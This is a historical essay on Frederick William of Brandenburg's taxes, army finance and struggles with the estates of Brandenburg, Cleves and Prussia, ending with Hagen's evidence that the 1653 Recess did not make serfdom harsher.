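To feed a regiment, a commissar had to work out how much money and grain each district could supply, which in practice meant assessing a tax. An office for army supply could therefore take over work that the estates had done for a century. Heinrich, in *Friedrich Wilhelm und die Berlin-Potsdamer Residenzlandschaft* (1990), dates the commissariat's administration from 1660 and regards it as the foundation of the army's finances. Before then, he writes, none of the regular taxes had officially gone towards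 the army's upkeep. Grants, emergency levies and subsidies had paid for it. From 1660 the army had a regular place in the tax system, and the jobs of the commissariat's officials depended on the tax continuing.

The government's assessments were often wrong. In 1686 its assessors drew up a register of farms in the Prignitz as a basis for the contribution, and Hagen has compared it with a 1727 rent roll from Stavenow. According to the register, an average large farm at Stavenow sowed 19.6 bushels of rye and 7.1 of barley and oats. The farmers actually sowed 24 bushels of rye and 24 of barley and oats. Hagen suspects that the landlords, who could collect more rent from a farmer who paid less tax, helped hide the difference.

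New surveys were difficult and expensive, and the government did not revise this one before the early nineteenth century. The Prignitz villages therefore paid the contribution according to a single register for more than a hundred years. The estates had granted it for six and a half years, but it had become a fixed charge on particular fields.

### The excise of 1667

Frederick William had failed to get a general excise in 1653. On 15 April 1667 he ordered one for the towns alone, to begin on 1 June. The full order is in German History in Documents and Images' *Introduction of the Excise Tax in the Towns of Brandenburg*. In it he explained that the towns were close to ruin and that public burdens should no longer fall only on the poor or only on land and houses. Under an excise, everyone would pay according to what they consumed.

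The table gives some of the rates. There were 24 groschen to the taler.

| Taxed item | Rate |
|---|---|
| Local beer, per bushel brewed | 2 groschen |
| Foreign beer, per tun | 12 groschen |
| Rhine wine, per firkin | 1 taler |
| Foreign brandy, per quart | 9 groschen |
| Wheat flour, per bushel | 2 groschen |
| Rye flour, per bushel | 1 groschen |
| Ox slaughtered for sale | 1 taler |
| Ox slaughtered at home | 12 groschen |
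| Salt, per ton | 4 groschen |
| Master craftsman, per quarter | 1 taler 12 groschen |
| Worker hired by the day, per quarter | 12 groschen |

The tax on wheat flour was twice the tax on rye flour, which spared poorer households a little. But everyone had to eat, and the flour tax took a larger share of a labourer's income than of a merchant's. Craftsmen and labourers also faced charges that were not taxes on consumption. A day labourer owed 12 groschen a quarter, or 2 taler a year, almost as much as a large farm had paid in direct tax in 1624. The order postponed these charges until the towns' finances had improved, except for journeymen, who had to start paying at once.

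Clergy, nobles, courtiers, officials and soldiers all had to pay. The Elector declared in advance that any exemption he granted by oversight would be void. An informer who reported untaxed goods received a quarter of their value.

The order contained several reassurances. The excise was to last three years, and any town could cancel it sooner. Existing collectors would handle it, supervised by magistrates and committees of burghers, so there would be no new salaried posts. The Elector promised that the proceeds would be used only for the welfare of the town that raised them. But each town had to send him quarterly accounts, from which he could see how much its trade would yield. He also ordered garrison commanders to help the collectors.

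The excise continued after its three-year term ended. When Frederick William died in 1688, Berlin had an excise director, a merchant named Stanislaus Rücker, and the government later extended the tax to most of the other provinces. The excise was easier to prolong than the contribution, a direct tax. To increase the contribution, the Elector had to demand a larger sum and divide it among the taxpayers, and the estates could oppose each increase. The excise yielded more as a town's population and trade grew, even if the rates stayed the same.

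Many townspeople also wanted the excise, because it ended the tax exemptions that leading families had often arranged for themselves. In some towns, ordinary burghers rose in its favour and forced the patricians to accept it. This gave the Elector allies there against the people who would normally have represented the town in the estates.

The excise also divided town and country by taxing them differently. Previously, the fixed register had spread any tax increase by the Elector over both. Now the towns paid an excise on goods, the villages paid the contribution on their farms, and noble manors were largely free of both. Nobles still paid the excise on what they bought in town, and rural breweries and alehouses paid it on the beer they sold. But a noble who objected to the contribution could no longer count on the towns to share his grievance, and the towns had little reason to defend an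 exemption that the nobles had refused to give up in 1653. *A History of Western Society* describes the towns dropping out of the estates one by one as the new taxes reached them.

### The Elector's advice on diets

Five weeks after the excise order, on 19 May 1667, Frederick William finished a political testament for his heir. His wife, Louise Henriette, was gravely ill and died a month later, and their eldest surviving son, Karl Emil, was twelve. The Elector copied the text himself and burned his draft. *Political Testament of Frederick William (“the Great Elector”)*, a translation in German History in Documents and Images, includes his advice on estates and armies.

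He told his son to keep the court small and match spending to income. A ruler with sound finances would not have to ask the estates for money or hold expensive diets, which he should avoid because "the more parliaments you hold, the more authority is taken from you". He warned that the estates always tried something that diminished the ruler's majesty. He also wrote that alliances were good but a ruler's own forces were better. In his view, other powers had taken him seriously only because of his soldiers, and he regretted having followed different advice at the start of his reign.

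Much of the testament concerns fortresses and stores. The heir was to build more storehouses and have an inventory sent to him every month or quarter. Once a year he should send inspectors without warning, and no commander was to lend anything out without the heir's knowledge. These are instructions for a standing army, which needs a steady income.

*A History of Western Society* presents the passage on diets as the Elector's strategy for managing the estates. Rohrschneider, in *Das politische Testament des ‚Großen Kurfürsten‘ Friedrich Wilhelm von Brandenburg von 1667*, cautions against reading the testament as an absolutist manifesto. In his view, it doesn't treat prince and estates as natural opponents or set out a plan for a unified state. Several passages support this reading. The Elector told his heir to invite prelates, lords and nobles often and speak with them graciously, and to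 let no one oppress his subjects in wartime, because his means came from theirs. But Rohrschneider adds that the Elector sometimes acted much more harshly than he advised, and justified this by necessity.

Frederick William's advice on diets is less aggressive than it looks in isolation. He told his son to become rich enough not to have to ask for taxes, above all by managing the crown's own property better, rather than to tax without consent. This was still a distant goal in 1667. The Elector did not find an official who could bring order to the domains in all his territories until 1683, when he found Dodo von Knyphausen. Knyphausen drew up the first proper budget for the Hohenzollern lands in 1685–86, and domain revenues more than doubled between 1681 and 1695. Until then the Elector had depended on the contribution, the excise and foreign money.

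### The army and its cost

The army grew in wartime and shrank in peacetime, but never back to its old size. The figures below come from Weapons and Warfare, EBSCO, Heinrich and *A History of Western Society*, and from the sums already given for 1653.

| Period | Soldiers | Money | Foreign subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1640–42 | about 5,000 in all; 3,000 in the field | hardly any tax revenue | share uncertain |
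| 1643–46 | 8,000 in the field | emergency levies | share uncertain |
| 1653 | uncertain | about 82,000 taler a year from the grant; at most about 50,000 from the Brandenburg domains | share uncertain |
| 1655–60 | 25,000 in the field | more than the grant allowed | share uncertain |
| 1670s | 38,000 in the field | heavy war taxes | share uncertain |
| 1680s | 20,000–30,000 | rising domain revenue | 200,000 taler a year from France in 1685 |
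| 1688 | about 30,000 | 1.5 million taler for army and fleet | about 13 percent at the French rate of 1685 |

The sums for 1653 and 1688 are not directly comparable. The 1653 sum covers only part of Brandenburg, while the army of 1688 drew on all the Elector's lands and had garrisons from Pillau in Prussia to Cleves on the Rhine. The taler also lost 14 percent of its value as a unit of account in 1667. *A History of Western Society* says that state revenue tripled during the reign, and estimates that a population of one million supported the 30,000 soldiers of 1688, or about one soldier for every 33 inhabitants.

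The 13 percent is a rough estimate, since the payment dates from 1685 and the spending from 1688. It suggests that by the end of the reign the Elector's own territories were paying for most of the army. Heinrich sees the 1.5 million taler as the first step towards doing without subsidies in peacetime. In October 1685, Knyphausen assured the Privy Council that growing domain revenues could replace the French money if Louis XIV withdrew it.

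Subsidies had been an alternative to money from the estates, but EBSCO notes that they forced the Elector into a series of temporary alliances. France also paid people around him. By Heinrich's account, the Elector's personal valet, Joachim Friedrich Kornmesser, had a salary of 882 taler a year and received an average of 1,350 more from the King of France between 1680 and 1684. Kornmesser attended the ailing Elector day and night, and an imperial envoy reported that he used these hours to promote French interests.

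A large army did not guarantee success either. In the 1670s Frederick William's troops drove the Swedes out of Germany, but Louis XIV intervened in the peace negotiations to rescue his Swedish allies. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Elector had to return everything he had conquered except a small strip on the frontier, though Sweden also gave up its share of some Pomeranian tolls. Frederick William already believed that his safety depended on arms, so this outcome gave him little reason to disband his army.

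### The assembly of 1683

In 1683 the Elector wanted a stamp tax and still consulted the nobles of the Altmark and Mittelmark, who sent representatives to one more assembly. They answered with grievances that Hagen describes as very bitter. The Elector's military, tax and judicial officials were growing ever more powerful, while the nobles had lost the right to run their own affairs and to give their advice.

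Apart from their old complaint about villagers' frivolous lawsuits, the nobles presented themselves as the farmers' defenders. They objected to the direct and indirect taxes farmers paid, the soldiers quartered on them, restrictions on selling grain and the high prices of goods made under government monopolies. Hagen allows that their concern may have been genuine, but they also had their own interest, since the government was now competing with them for what the farms produced. In 1653 they had protected their manors from the contribution and let it fall on their villagers, but thirty years later they were complaining of their own losses from it.

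The assembly did not halt the growth of the Elector's administration, and the nobility of the two districts did not meet in this form again before the old regime collapsed in 1806. However, German History in Documents and Images stresses that the estates and their financial offices kept significant authority after 1653. In 1688 the house that held their treasuries still stood in Berlin, barely 300 metres from the Elector's rooms.

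## What happened in Cleves and the Duchy of Prussia, where the estates resisted?

When Elector Frederick William kept collecting taxes after 1660, the Brandenburg estates had no foreign power to turn to. The estates of Cleves and Mark, two neighbouring western territories that negotiated together, could turn to the Dutch Republic, and those of the Duchy of Prussia could turn to the King of Poland. In both places Frederick William made little progress until the foreign protector withdrew, and he then used soldiers as well as negotiation.

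### Why Cleves-Mark was harder to buy

Much of what the Brandenburg nobles gained in 1653 was useful only to lords who farmed with their villagers' labour. *Absolutism in Action* (Gothelf, 1998) contrasts this eastern system with the one common in western Germany, where tenants leased land and paid in cash or kind. A landlord in Cleves had few serfs to recover and little need for other people's plough teams, so the Elector could not offer him much by confirming his power over villagers.

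The towns were also stronger. Wesel, Rees and Emmerich were Rhine ports with Dutch garrisons, and they led the opposition to a standing army. At the diet of 1649 the estates made Frederick William promise to keep no troops in the country without their consent and to withdraw those already in the fortresses of Hamm and Lippstadt. He left the garrisons in place, even though this meant losing large taxes the estates had agreed to pay.

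The estates took the dispute to the Emperor and the Imperial Diet in August 1653, together with the estates of Jülich and Berg, who had quarrels with their own ruler. Haeften's edition of the negotiations, *Urkunden und Actenstücke zur Geschichte des Kurfürsten Friedrich Wilhelm von Brandenburg*, has a chapter on this deputation and on an "Executionsrecess" of the same year, which, judging by its name, dealt with carrying out earlier promises.

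The estates' right to appeal to outsiders against their prince was legally debatable, but they had done so regularly during the inheritance dispute at the start of the century. Opgenoorth, in Heinrich's collection, reports that the Elector and his councillors privately judged the deputation illegal but did not say so in public, apparently because they saw that the estates were divided and hoped to benefit from the division.

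The deputation's spokesman, Baron Dietrich Karl von Wilich zu Winnenthal, belonged to the Catholic minority of the nobility. Most other nobles and the leading families of the large towns were Calvinists. They grew uneasy when a regional assembly at Essen, led by the Count Palatine of Neuburg and the Bishop of Münster, went badly for the Protestants. The Count Palatine then settled with his own estates, so the deputation was now directed against Frederick William alone. The Elector's governor in Cleves, Johann Moritz of Nassau-Siegen, skilfully encouraged rumours of a Catholic offensive and a war with the Dutch.

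Wilich ignored urgent warnings from the people who had sent him and kept working with the Count Palatine. In July 1654 he travelled home, and the Elector's soldiers seized him and took him to Spandau, near Berlin. The Elector had little proof of treason until his men read the papers Wilich was carrying. The estates protested only that holding a native outside the country broke their privileges. They had already dropped their demand about Hamm and Lippstadt. Wilich confessed, asked for mercy and went free. He later made a second career serving the Bishop of Münster.

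### The recesses of 1660–61

Because of the Northern War, the Dutch needed Frederick William as an ally and stopped protecting the Cleves estates against him, so he levied taxes in Cleves without a vote of the estates. The estates protested, but their own local officials collected the money because the War Commissariat still had no staff there. Opgenoorth thinks it impossible to tell how far the officials acted from fear of the soldiers and how far because they understood the political situation.

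After the war, the Elector had the estates accept new terms in the recesses of 1660 and 1661. They lost their veto over troops and their freedom to deal with foreign powers, so the Elector recovered what he needed for an army. They kept their right to consent to taxes, their right to meet on their own initiative, and the preference for natives in public office.

The estates had missed a better opportunity some years earlier, when they forbade local officials to collect taxes for the Berg campaign. They had a fairly clear legal case and Dutch support, and Opgenoorth believes they could have renounced the Elector altogether. He finds no sign that they wanted to, and suspects that they still took seriously the idea that God had appointed their prince. But estates in the western territories kept a relatively strong role in regional government until the end of the old Prussian state, which suggests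 that the settlement of 1660–61 was a real compromise.

### How the Prussian estates lost Poland

The estates of the Duchy of Prussia met in three chambers. The great lords and district councillors sat in the first, the other nobles and some free landowners in the second, and the towns in the third, where Königsberg was by far the most powerful. Four High Councillors (*Oberräte*), all natives, ran the government.

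As overlord, the King of Poland guaranteed the Prussian estates' constitution. His court heard final appeals from the Duchy, he arbitrated public and private complaints, and he could temporarily remove a Prussian from the Duke's jurisdiction by granting a letter of safe conduct. Early in his reign, Frederick William had to get the King to order the Lutheran city of Königsberg not to disturb the Calvinist funeral he wanted to hold for his father in the castle church (Rachel 1905, *Der Grofse Kurfürst und die ostpreufsischen Stände 1640-1688*).

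Frederick William gained sovereignty over Prussia through the Northern War. He fought first beside Sweden and then beside Poland, and each recognised him as sovereign there, without an overlord, in return for his help. Poland did so in the treaties of Wehlau and Bromberg in 1657. According to Gothelf, the Habsburgs pressed the Polish king to agree because they wanted Frederick William's vote in the coming imperial election. The Peace of Oliva confirmed his sovereignty in 1660. In 1657 he replaced the appeal to Poland with a high court of his own and appointed a governor, Prince Bogusław Radziwiłł, who was a Calvinist and not a native.

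Nobody had consulted the estates, although their constitution required their knowledge and consent for any agreement affecting the country. They complained that without this rule a ruler could give them away "like apples and pears". The historian Johann Gustav Droysen argued that they had no right to complain, because the Elector had already broken the old legal order by a treaty with Sweden in January 1656, on the advice of some members of the estates. Rachel rejects this because the estates as a body had never given up their rights. He adds that the Elector knew he was acting unlawfully and kept the estates out of the negotiations because he feared they would obstruct him.

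Otto von Schwerin, the Elector's leading minister, advised him in March 1658 to summon the estates quickly, while the army was still in Prussia and everyone wanted peace. Frederick William feared a revolt and waited three years. Meanwhile he kept levying taxes that the estates had not approved, even after the peace, while the harvests failed.

### The long diet of 1661–63

The diet finally opened in May 1661. The preacher at the opening displeased the deputies by telling them that privileges were only private laws. The Elector wanted the deputies to recognise his sovereignty and pay for his troops, but they wanted their rights secured first.

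On 16 November the estates recognised the Elector as sovereign, while still protesting at how the treaties had been made. Most of Königsberg's guilds refused to join them. The two sides then had to settle what sovereignty meant. The estates argued that Poland could transfer only the rights it had held, so everything inside the Duchy should stay as it was. The Elector relied on a clause of the Wehlau treaty that preserved old rights only where they did not conflict with it. In December he sent the estates a complete new constitution that his advisers had drafted without them. The estates were outraged, and after months of argument he had to give it up.

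Resistance in Königsberg centred on Hieronymus Roth, the head of the aldermen's court in Kneiphof, one of the city's three towns. Roth held that the law of the Duchy rested on a contract between Poland, the Duke and the estates, and that two of the parties could not change it without the third. In his words, the King could not "cut off a free people without their consent". Schwerin persuaded the three town councils to recall Roth as a deputy, but the recall sharpened the quarrel between the councils and the craftsmen, who continued to support him. Roth also made contact with Poland.

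By the summer of 1662 some citizens were saying they would rather give themselves to the devil than go on living under such a yoke. To keep the Elector away, people in Königsberg spread a rumour of plague and carried three empty coffins out of a house in Kneiphof. He came anyway in October, with almost 3,000 soldiers and a plan to bombard the city if necessary, and Königsberg gave him a splendid reception.

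The Elector's men captured Roth by a trick. The four High Councillors and the mayors of the three towns tried him, so the court was at least Prussian. Roth plausibly denied doing anything except defend the country's privileges, but he weakened his case by admitting that the Elector's sovereignty was lawful. Schwerin hinted that a confession might bring a pardon, but Roth did not confess. He was imprisoned in the fortress of Peitz in Brandenburg until his death in 1678.

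The arrest ended the open resistance in Königsberg, but the talks lasted almost another year. The citizens now became more cooperative than the nobles. Radziwiłł had suspected all along that the nobles had given way only because they expected Königsberg to win the fight for them. Frederick William stayed for a year and wrote that he did nothing there but fume inwardly and swallow bitter pills.

The table compares the estates' main demands with the outcome. It draws on Rachel, except for the terms of the excise, which come from Gothelf.

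| What the estates wanted | What they got in 1663 |
|---|---|
| Confirmation of all their privileges | Yes, except where a privilege conflicted with the Wehlau treaty |
| An oath from each new ruler before they did homage | A written confirmation when they did homage |
| Release from obedience if a ruler broke his word | Nothing |
| The King of Poland as guarantor or arbitrator | No; some Prussians could attend when the two rulers renewed their treaties |
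| Consent to every important act concerning the Duchy | A promise to ask for their "advice, opinion and pleasure" |
| Consent to war | Consent to wars begun on Prussia's account, except in cases of necessity |
| No tax without consent | Yes; they granted an excise for three years, with natives in charge of it |

The two chambers dominated by landowners approved the excise, and the towns paid it. Part of the urban chamber opposed it to the end. As in Brandenburg, nobles reached an agreement with the Elector at other people's expense, although here the towns had seats in the diet and could vote against the tax.

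In October 1663 the estates did homage to Frederick William as their sovereign duke. The district councillors said they did so with a heavy heart.

### The kidnapping of Kalckstein

The estates had lost their legal right to appeal to Poland, but many of them still hoped for its help. Christian Ludwig von Kalckstein, a nobleman who had served in the Polish army, had spoken for the opposition at the long diet. He then became captain of the district of Oletzko and got into trouble for irregularities in his administration. Opgenoorth describes him as brutal, corrupt and scheming. Relatives with whom he had quarrelled accused him, probably falsely, of plotting to murder the Elector. His trial in 1668 was conducted improperly and ended in a fine.

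Kalckstein fled to Warsaw in 1670 instead of paying and claimed to speak for the Prussian estates. The diet meeting in Königsberg disowned him at the Elector's request. Poland refused to hand him over, so soldiers abducted him from Warsaw, in clear violation of international law. A Prussian court had already condemned him to death in his absence. The Elector ordered a second trial, at which interrogators tortured Kalckstein in breach of the estates' privileges. Frederick William believed there was a wide conspiracy and wanted names, but learned nothing of value. Kalckstein was beheaded in 1672.

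The Elector's fears had some basis. Members of the diet of 1670–71 had secret contacts in Poland, where some politicians boasted of dividing up the Duchy, and the nobles and the citizens of Königsberg had joined forces for the first time in decades. Still, Rachel concludes that Kalckstein was acting on his own account and regards his execution as a deliberate warning to others. This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that Kalckstein was a serious danger.

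### Necessity against privilege

These quarrels stemmed from a disagreement about the nature of the estates' rights. The estates regarded them as mutual contracts that neither side could cancel alone. Frederick William held that God had given him his office and that he answered to God for the country's safety. He called privileges an ornament to a country if nobody abused them, but said that in an emergency the country's welfare was the highest law.

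The estates had the better legal case. Successive dukes and kings had granted or confirmed their main rights between 1540 and 1617, and Frederick William had confirmed them himself early in his reign. Their case did not depend on their claim that their freedom dated from a voluntary submission to Poland in 1454. That claim exaggerated the age of their case, because a peace of 1466 had returned the eastern part of Prussia to its former rulers, the Teutonic Order, under Polish overlordship.

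Frederick William also could not rely on the imperial recess of 1654, because Prussia lay outside the Empire. In 1655 two of his advisers, Count Waldeck and Thomas von dem Knesebeck, saw this difficulty and suggested bringing the Duchy back into the Empire.

The Elector had a stronger case on the need for soldiers. The estates preferred the traditional militia, but Stefan Hartmann, also writing in Heinrich's collection, shows that only 326 of the 5,568 villagers liable to serve appeared at a general muster in 1639, and most of those were unfit. In April 1655, with war approaching, the estates answered that if the militia was not enough they must take refuge in God, and asked the Elector to proclaim days of prayer. They said they would gladly pay for three regiments but could not afford it. Later that year they did vote money for troops.

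It is harder to judge how far Frederick William brought the danger on himself. Johannes Kunisch, in the same volume, argues that a seventeenth-century prince could not opt out of the struggle for territory and reputation, because a state that stood aside would not survive. This is largely convincing for 1655. Sweden and Poland were about to fight on both sides of the Duchy, so its location exposed it to the war whatever the Elector decided. Gothelf thinks he would probably have lost Prussia if he had fought for Poland at that point.

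But the Elector had aims beyond defending himself. Rachel notes that people in Berlin were already discussing Prussian independence as a prize while they prepared for the war, and suspects that the idea came from Waldeck. The Elector also joined Sweden without consulting the estates, which exposed the Duchy to revenge from Poland and its Tatar allies. Older accounts put the dead at 23,000 and the captives, who were taken into slavery, at 34,000. More recent research on the Tatar raids puts the figures at about 500 dead and 5,300 captives.

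After the Northern War, the dispute shifted to dangers outside Prussia. The estates said that necessity meant an attack on their own country, and that threats to Cleves, the Turks and the King of France did not concern them. They were right in law, and a French army on the Rhine was no direct threat to Königsberg. But the Elector's other lands had paid heavily for the Northern War, much of which he fought in and over Prussia. If each territory had paid only for its own defence, the Duchy would have had to fight that war with its militia. The nobles overstated their case badly in 1672 when they complained of eighteen years of taxes "without necessity", since enemy troops had burned Prussian villages during some of those years.

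In the winter of 1678–79 a Swedish army invaded the Duchy. Frederick William could say this proved his point, since a war that had begun far away had reached Prussia. The estates could reply that the Swedes came because Frederick William was fighting Sweden for Pomerania. Both were right, because sharing a ruler gave the scattered territories a common defence but also exposed each of them to the others' enemies.

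That left the question of who should decide when an emergency existed. The estates said that if the Elector alone decided, their consent to taxes was worthless. He replied that the head might see a danger before the limbs could feel it, and that he could not leave the country's safety to a few obstinate people. The estates offered to help whenever he showed them the evidence beforehand. Given their record in 1655, he had some reason to doubt that they would act in time, but he also refused to accept any limit on his own judgement. When they asked him in 1663 to define necessity, he said only that it meant chiefly superior force. From 1666 he wrote an exception for unforeseen emergencies into each new assurance he gave them, which let him keep almost any promise about taxes and still collect what he wanted.

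### How he combined bargaining and force

Opgenoorth finds a pattern in these conflicts. The Elector avoided a direct fight with all the estates of a territory at once. He separated a person or group with whom he no longer expected to agree from the majority, then used force against them. This frightened the rest into compromise. In the long negotiations that followed, he gave way on many points but insisted on keeping his standing army.

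Wilich and Roth fit this description well. The Elector's men worked to separate each man from his supporters before his arrest, and the Elector still had to bargain afterwards. Kalckstein fits it less well, because the diet had already disowned him and his torture and death did not win the Elector any agreement.

The Elector was similarly careful with taxes. He disliked quartering soldiers on people who did not pay, because ruined households paid no tax the following year.

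Königsberg had walls and its own militia, and for years Frederick William preferred to negotiate its taxes separately. In 1674 the city refused to pay a tax that the other two chambers had approved. He had made peace with France the year before and had troops to spare in Prussia. At dawn one day, his troops occupied the gates and disarmed the militia. After the city gave way on the tax, he returned its keys and let it keep its soldiers.

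Opgenoorth stresses this restraint, and says that the Elector taxed whole territories without a vote only in wartime. Rachel's evidence shows an exception in Prussia, where the Elector ordered contributions that the estates had not granted in the autumn of 1673, after making peace, and met no serious resistance. The nobles gathered in Königsberg early the next year and threatened to turn to Poland, but Poland was too weak to act. Poland again did nothing during the Swedish invasion, and after 1679 the Prussian estates stopped looking abroad for help.

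## Did the Recess make serfdom harsher?

In Brandenburg, Frederick William never had to arrest opponents, as he did Wilich and Roth elsewhere. According to the older account, this was because he had secured the nobles' cooperation in 1653 by letting them demand more from their villagers. If so, the villagers should have been worse off afterwards than before the Thirty Years' War, with longer labour services, higher rents or lower wages.

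### The older claim

The best-known versions of the claim are in F. L. Carsten's *The Origins of Prussia* (1954) and Hans Rosenberg's *Bureaucracy, Aristocracy, and Autocracy* (1958), both written by refugees from Nazi Germany. Hagen opens his attack on them by quoting both. Carsten wrote that the Elector used the Junkers' class interests to draw them into an alliance with the crown, and that the serfs were "too down-trodden to revolt". In Rosenberg's account, the Elector "confirmed and enlarged" the nobles' privileges and their practical freedom to tyrannise the people who worked the land, and serfdom then grew more severe until late in the eighteenth century.

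*Descent of the Sonderweg* (Hagen 1991) explains that Rosenberg wanted to know how Nazism had been possible and found much of the answer in the long dominance of the Junkers. He knew that villagers had tried to defend themselves but thought their efforts had made very little difference. In East Germany, Günter Vogler and Klaus Vetter reached a similar conclusion from Marxist premises. Even West German historians who doubted Rosenberg's political account, such as Peter Baumgart and Gerd Heinrich, accepted that the 1653 settlement had secured or strengthened the Junkers' hold on the peasantry.

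A sound economic argument supports the claim. A lord who had lost half his farmers could bid for new ones, or he could use his powers to hold those he still had and take more from each. As villagers became scarcer, lords had more to gain from keeping them from leaving. The Recess gave lords some means of doing so, including a rule for recovering runaway serfs, and the Neumark settlement let them force a farmer's second son onto an empty holding. Hagen agrees that the nobles and the government repeatedly tried coercion in the following decades, but he denies that it worked.

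### Hagen's evidence

To show this, Hagen uses records of what lords paid and received. For wages, he relies on the legal ceilings that the nobles had helped to set and on official complaints that nobody obeyed them. For rents, he uses estate papers. Whenever the Stavenow estate changed owners or was leased, appraisers listed its farms and what each one owed, because a buyer wanted to know what he was paying for. For disputes that reached Berlin, Hagen uses the Privy Council's minutes and lawsuit files.

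These records are only indirect evidence of how villagers lived. Actual earnings were probably above the legal ceilings, and the estate papers list what the lord claimed, which could be more than he got. But both errors make the lords look stronger than they were, so Hagen can use the records against the older claim with some confidence.

For the period before the war, Hagen could draw on his earlier work. *How Mighty the Junkers?* (Hagen 1985) covers rents and profits in the sixteenth century, when the Junkers earned solid and sometimes rich incomes from their manors.

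### What a ploughman could earn

A new labour statute, which Hagen dates to 1683, raised the maximum legal cash wage for a fully skilled ploughman in the Mittelmark from about 9 taler a year in 1644 to an average of 12.7. This was an increase of 37 percent, or 32 percent in real terms. Most women and less skilled men earned much less in cash, and Hagen uses the ploughmen's wages only to follow the trend.

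The rise came at a bad time for landlords, because grain prices fell in the 1660s and 1670s to their lowest level of the century. The Stavenow estate's yearly profit in 1666 was 44 percent of its 1614 level, and in 1694 it was still only 79 percent. The lord had too few villagers to plough for him, so he had to keep his own animals. The manor had used twelve oxen in 1614, but in 1694 it had 36 to 40 oxen and 8 to 12 horses, although it was farming only 62 percent as much land. Its sixteen regular workers cost as large a share of net income as twenty-seven had a century earlier.

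In the Neumark the government tried to hold wages down by force. A statute of 1685 kept the maximum wages of 1646 or lowered them. It also made free lodgers the hereditary subjects of the local lord once they had lived in one place for four years. Farmers who could not pay their taxes or perform their labour services could be demoted to farm servants. Villagers, servants and rural craftsmen resisted, and some of the clergy may have encouraged them by refusing to pronounce the statute legitimate. In 1687 the government issued a "clarification" that kept the rule about lodgers but raised wages. In three counties the maximum for a skilled ploughman was now 50 percent higher than in 1646, or 43 percent higher in real terms.

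Wages were highest in the Uckermark, the district of strict serfdom. A ploughman there who was strong enough to carry six bushels of grain could claim 10 to 13 taler in cash, and his employer also had to sow four to six bushels of grain for him or pay him 4 to 6 taler instead. He received housing, fuel and food as well. The lords had unusually wide legal powers over their serfs, but too few serfs remained, so they had to pay for other workers.

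### Why the labour laws failed

The statute of 1683 shows what the nobles wanted from the law. Themenportal Europäische Geschichte's *Quellen zur landesfürstlichen Norm und herrschaftlichen Praxis zu Leibeigenschaft und Gesindeordnung* (2010) reprints the statute's opening sections, dated December 1681, with an appendix of April 1683. In the Mittelmark and the Prignitz, farmers' and cottagers' children who stayed in farm work and whom their parents could spare had to offer to work for the family's lord before working elsewhere. Any child the lord wanted owed him three years. The lord kept first claim after that, and anyone who slipped away to another employer was to be sent to the nearest fortress.

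The government could not enforce this law. In 1691 it complained that people observed the statute in only a few districts and that parties to disputes in the high court pleaded ignorance of it. It told church officials to have every pastor read the text from the pulpit once a year. In 1695 it admitted that the law was "almost a dead letter". By 1698 it had given up on the clergy and ordered the lords' own courts to have an extract read out. This was unlikely to work, since the nobles' own representatives had been complaining that lords ignored the statute both as judges and as employers.

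The lords were the main reason the wage maximum failed. As a group they wanted low wages, but each also wanted his harvest in, and a lord who kept to the maximum could lose his ploughman to a neighbour who paid more. The lord's court was supposed to punish employers who overpaid, but the lord was often one of them. In 1654 the government sent a Neumark sheriff to investigate illegal wages and told him to put masters and servants under oath, because both "gladly conceal the truth". Hagen doubts that the sheriff dared to interrogate many Junkers.

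Lords gave way on smaller things too. In 1660 the Neumark authorities denounced workers who demanded strong beer from their employers, and wanted brewers to make at least fourteen barrels from twenty-four bushels of barley. The nobles feared that thin beer would cost them workers, and the government reluctantly settled for twelve barrels. In 1670 it advised landlords to resist demands for meals on labour days, but to offer something in their place "so that the subjects will stay where they are". In 1672 it conceded that workers on crown and private estates were still illegally making their employers share the harvest with them.

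Villagers could also move to deserted farms. The Elector's 1661 decree on these farms, which he justified by the "very ruined" state of the country, let a farmer's son live rent-free for six years on a private estate, even if its owner objected. This weakened every lord trying to collect full dues from farmers already settled. The nobles had predicted that settlers would disappear when the free years ended, and they were partly right. The government denounced settlers who did this in the statute of 1683.

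Others avoided taking on farms of their own. The government complained in 1670 that farmers' children refused to take over empty holdings, and that many country people lived as lodgers, worked by the day, set their own wages and paid no taxes. It ruled that anyone who had lived in a place for three years could be made to take a steady job or a farm. Lodgers without land were hard to tax and had less to lose by moving on than farmers, who would leave behind buildings, animals and crops.

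The government had an interest in filling farms with taxpayers. In 1667 and again in 1670, Frederick William denounced nobles who added deserted farms to their manors or even drove out settled farmers to get the land. He said he had seen this himself in various places, called it "shameful" and ordered the estates to stop it. They answered that he should not blame the whole nobility for what a few had done. Villagers could use such quarrels and, according to German History in Documents and Images, learned to play the nobles off against the state.

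### Rents at Stavenow

In four Stavenow villages, Hagen can follow the dues of the large farms for more than a century. The table gives averages per farm.

| Period | Days of labour a week, with a team | Grain rent a year, in bushels of rye |
|---|---|---|
| 1618–47 | 3 | 7 |
| 1694–1700 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1727 | 2.8 | 7.4 |

Half a day a week came to about twenty-six days of ploughing or hauling a year, for which the lord needed other animals and men. The grain rent fell by almost half. By 1694–1700, the period these figures cover, farmers had resettled most of the deserted farms and used up their free years. Earlier losses were probably greater, since many farms still stood empty and paid nothing.

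In the 1720s the lord of Stavenow pressed his farmers hard to return to the old terms. In 1727, seventy-four years after the Recess, they accepted a settlement that required almost as much labour as before the war and lasted until the reforms of the early nineteenth century. In return, they could pay cash instead of working, and most did so for at least one day a week. They also reduced their old duty to haul goods for the manor and leased some of the lord's meadows on good terms.

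### One farm's harvest

Hagen also works out who received what from an average large farm at Stavenow at about this time. The farm sowed 24 bushels of rye a year and harvested about three and a half for each bushel sown, or 84 bushels in all. The bushel figures in the table are calculated from Hagen's percentages.

| Use of the rye harvest | Share | Bushels |
|---|---|---|
| Seed for the next year | 28.6% | 24 |
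| Lord | 18.2% | 15.3 |
| State | 15.7% | 13.2 |
| Household | 37.5% | 31.5 |

The lord's 15.3 bushels are 7.4 of grain rent and about 8 bushels' worth of cash, which the farmer paid to be free of one day's labour a week. The state's share is the contribution and the charges for feeding and quartering troops. It would have been larger if the tax register had recorded all the farm's fields.

The household also grew barley. Hagen values the rye and barley together, net of seed, at 69 taler. The lord took about 12.6 taler of this and the state 11.2, which left the household about 45 taler, or 65 percent. The family ate much of this grain. It could also earn money by selling horses and other livestock, vegetables and fruit, spinning flax, and carting goods.

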